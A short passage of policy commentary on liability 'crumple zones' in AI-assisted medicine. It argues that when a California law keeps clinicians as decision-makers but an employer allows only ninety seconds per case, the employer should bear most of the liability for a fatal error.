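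Limits on delegation carry the greatest risk of creating crumple zones. California's AB 1979, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 947, requires licensed professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice. That requirement makes sense if a doctor has the time and knowledge to disagree with the machine. If her employer gives her only ninety seconds a case and she approves a fatal dose, a fair rule would make the employer bear most of the liability, because it set the time limit.
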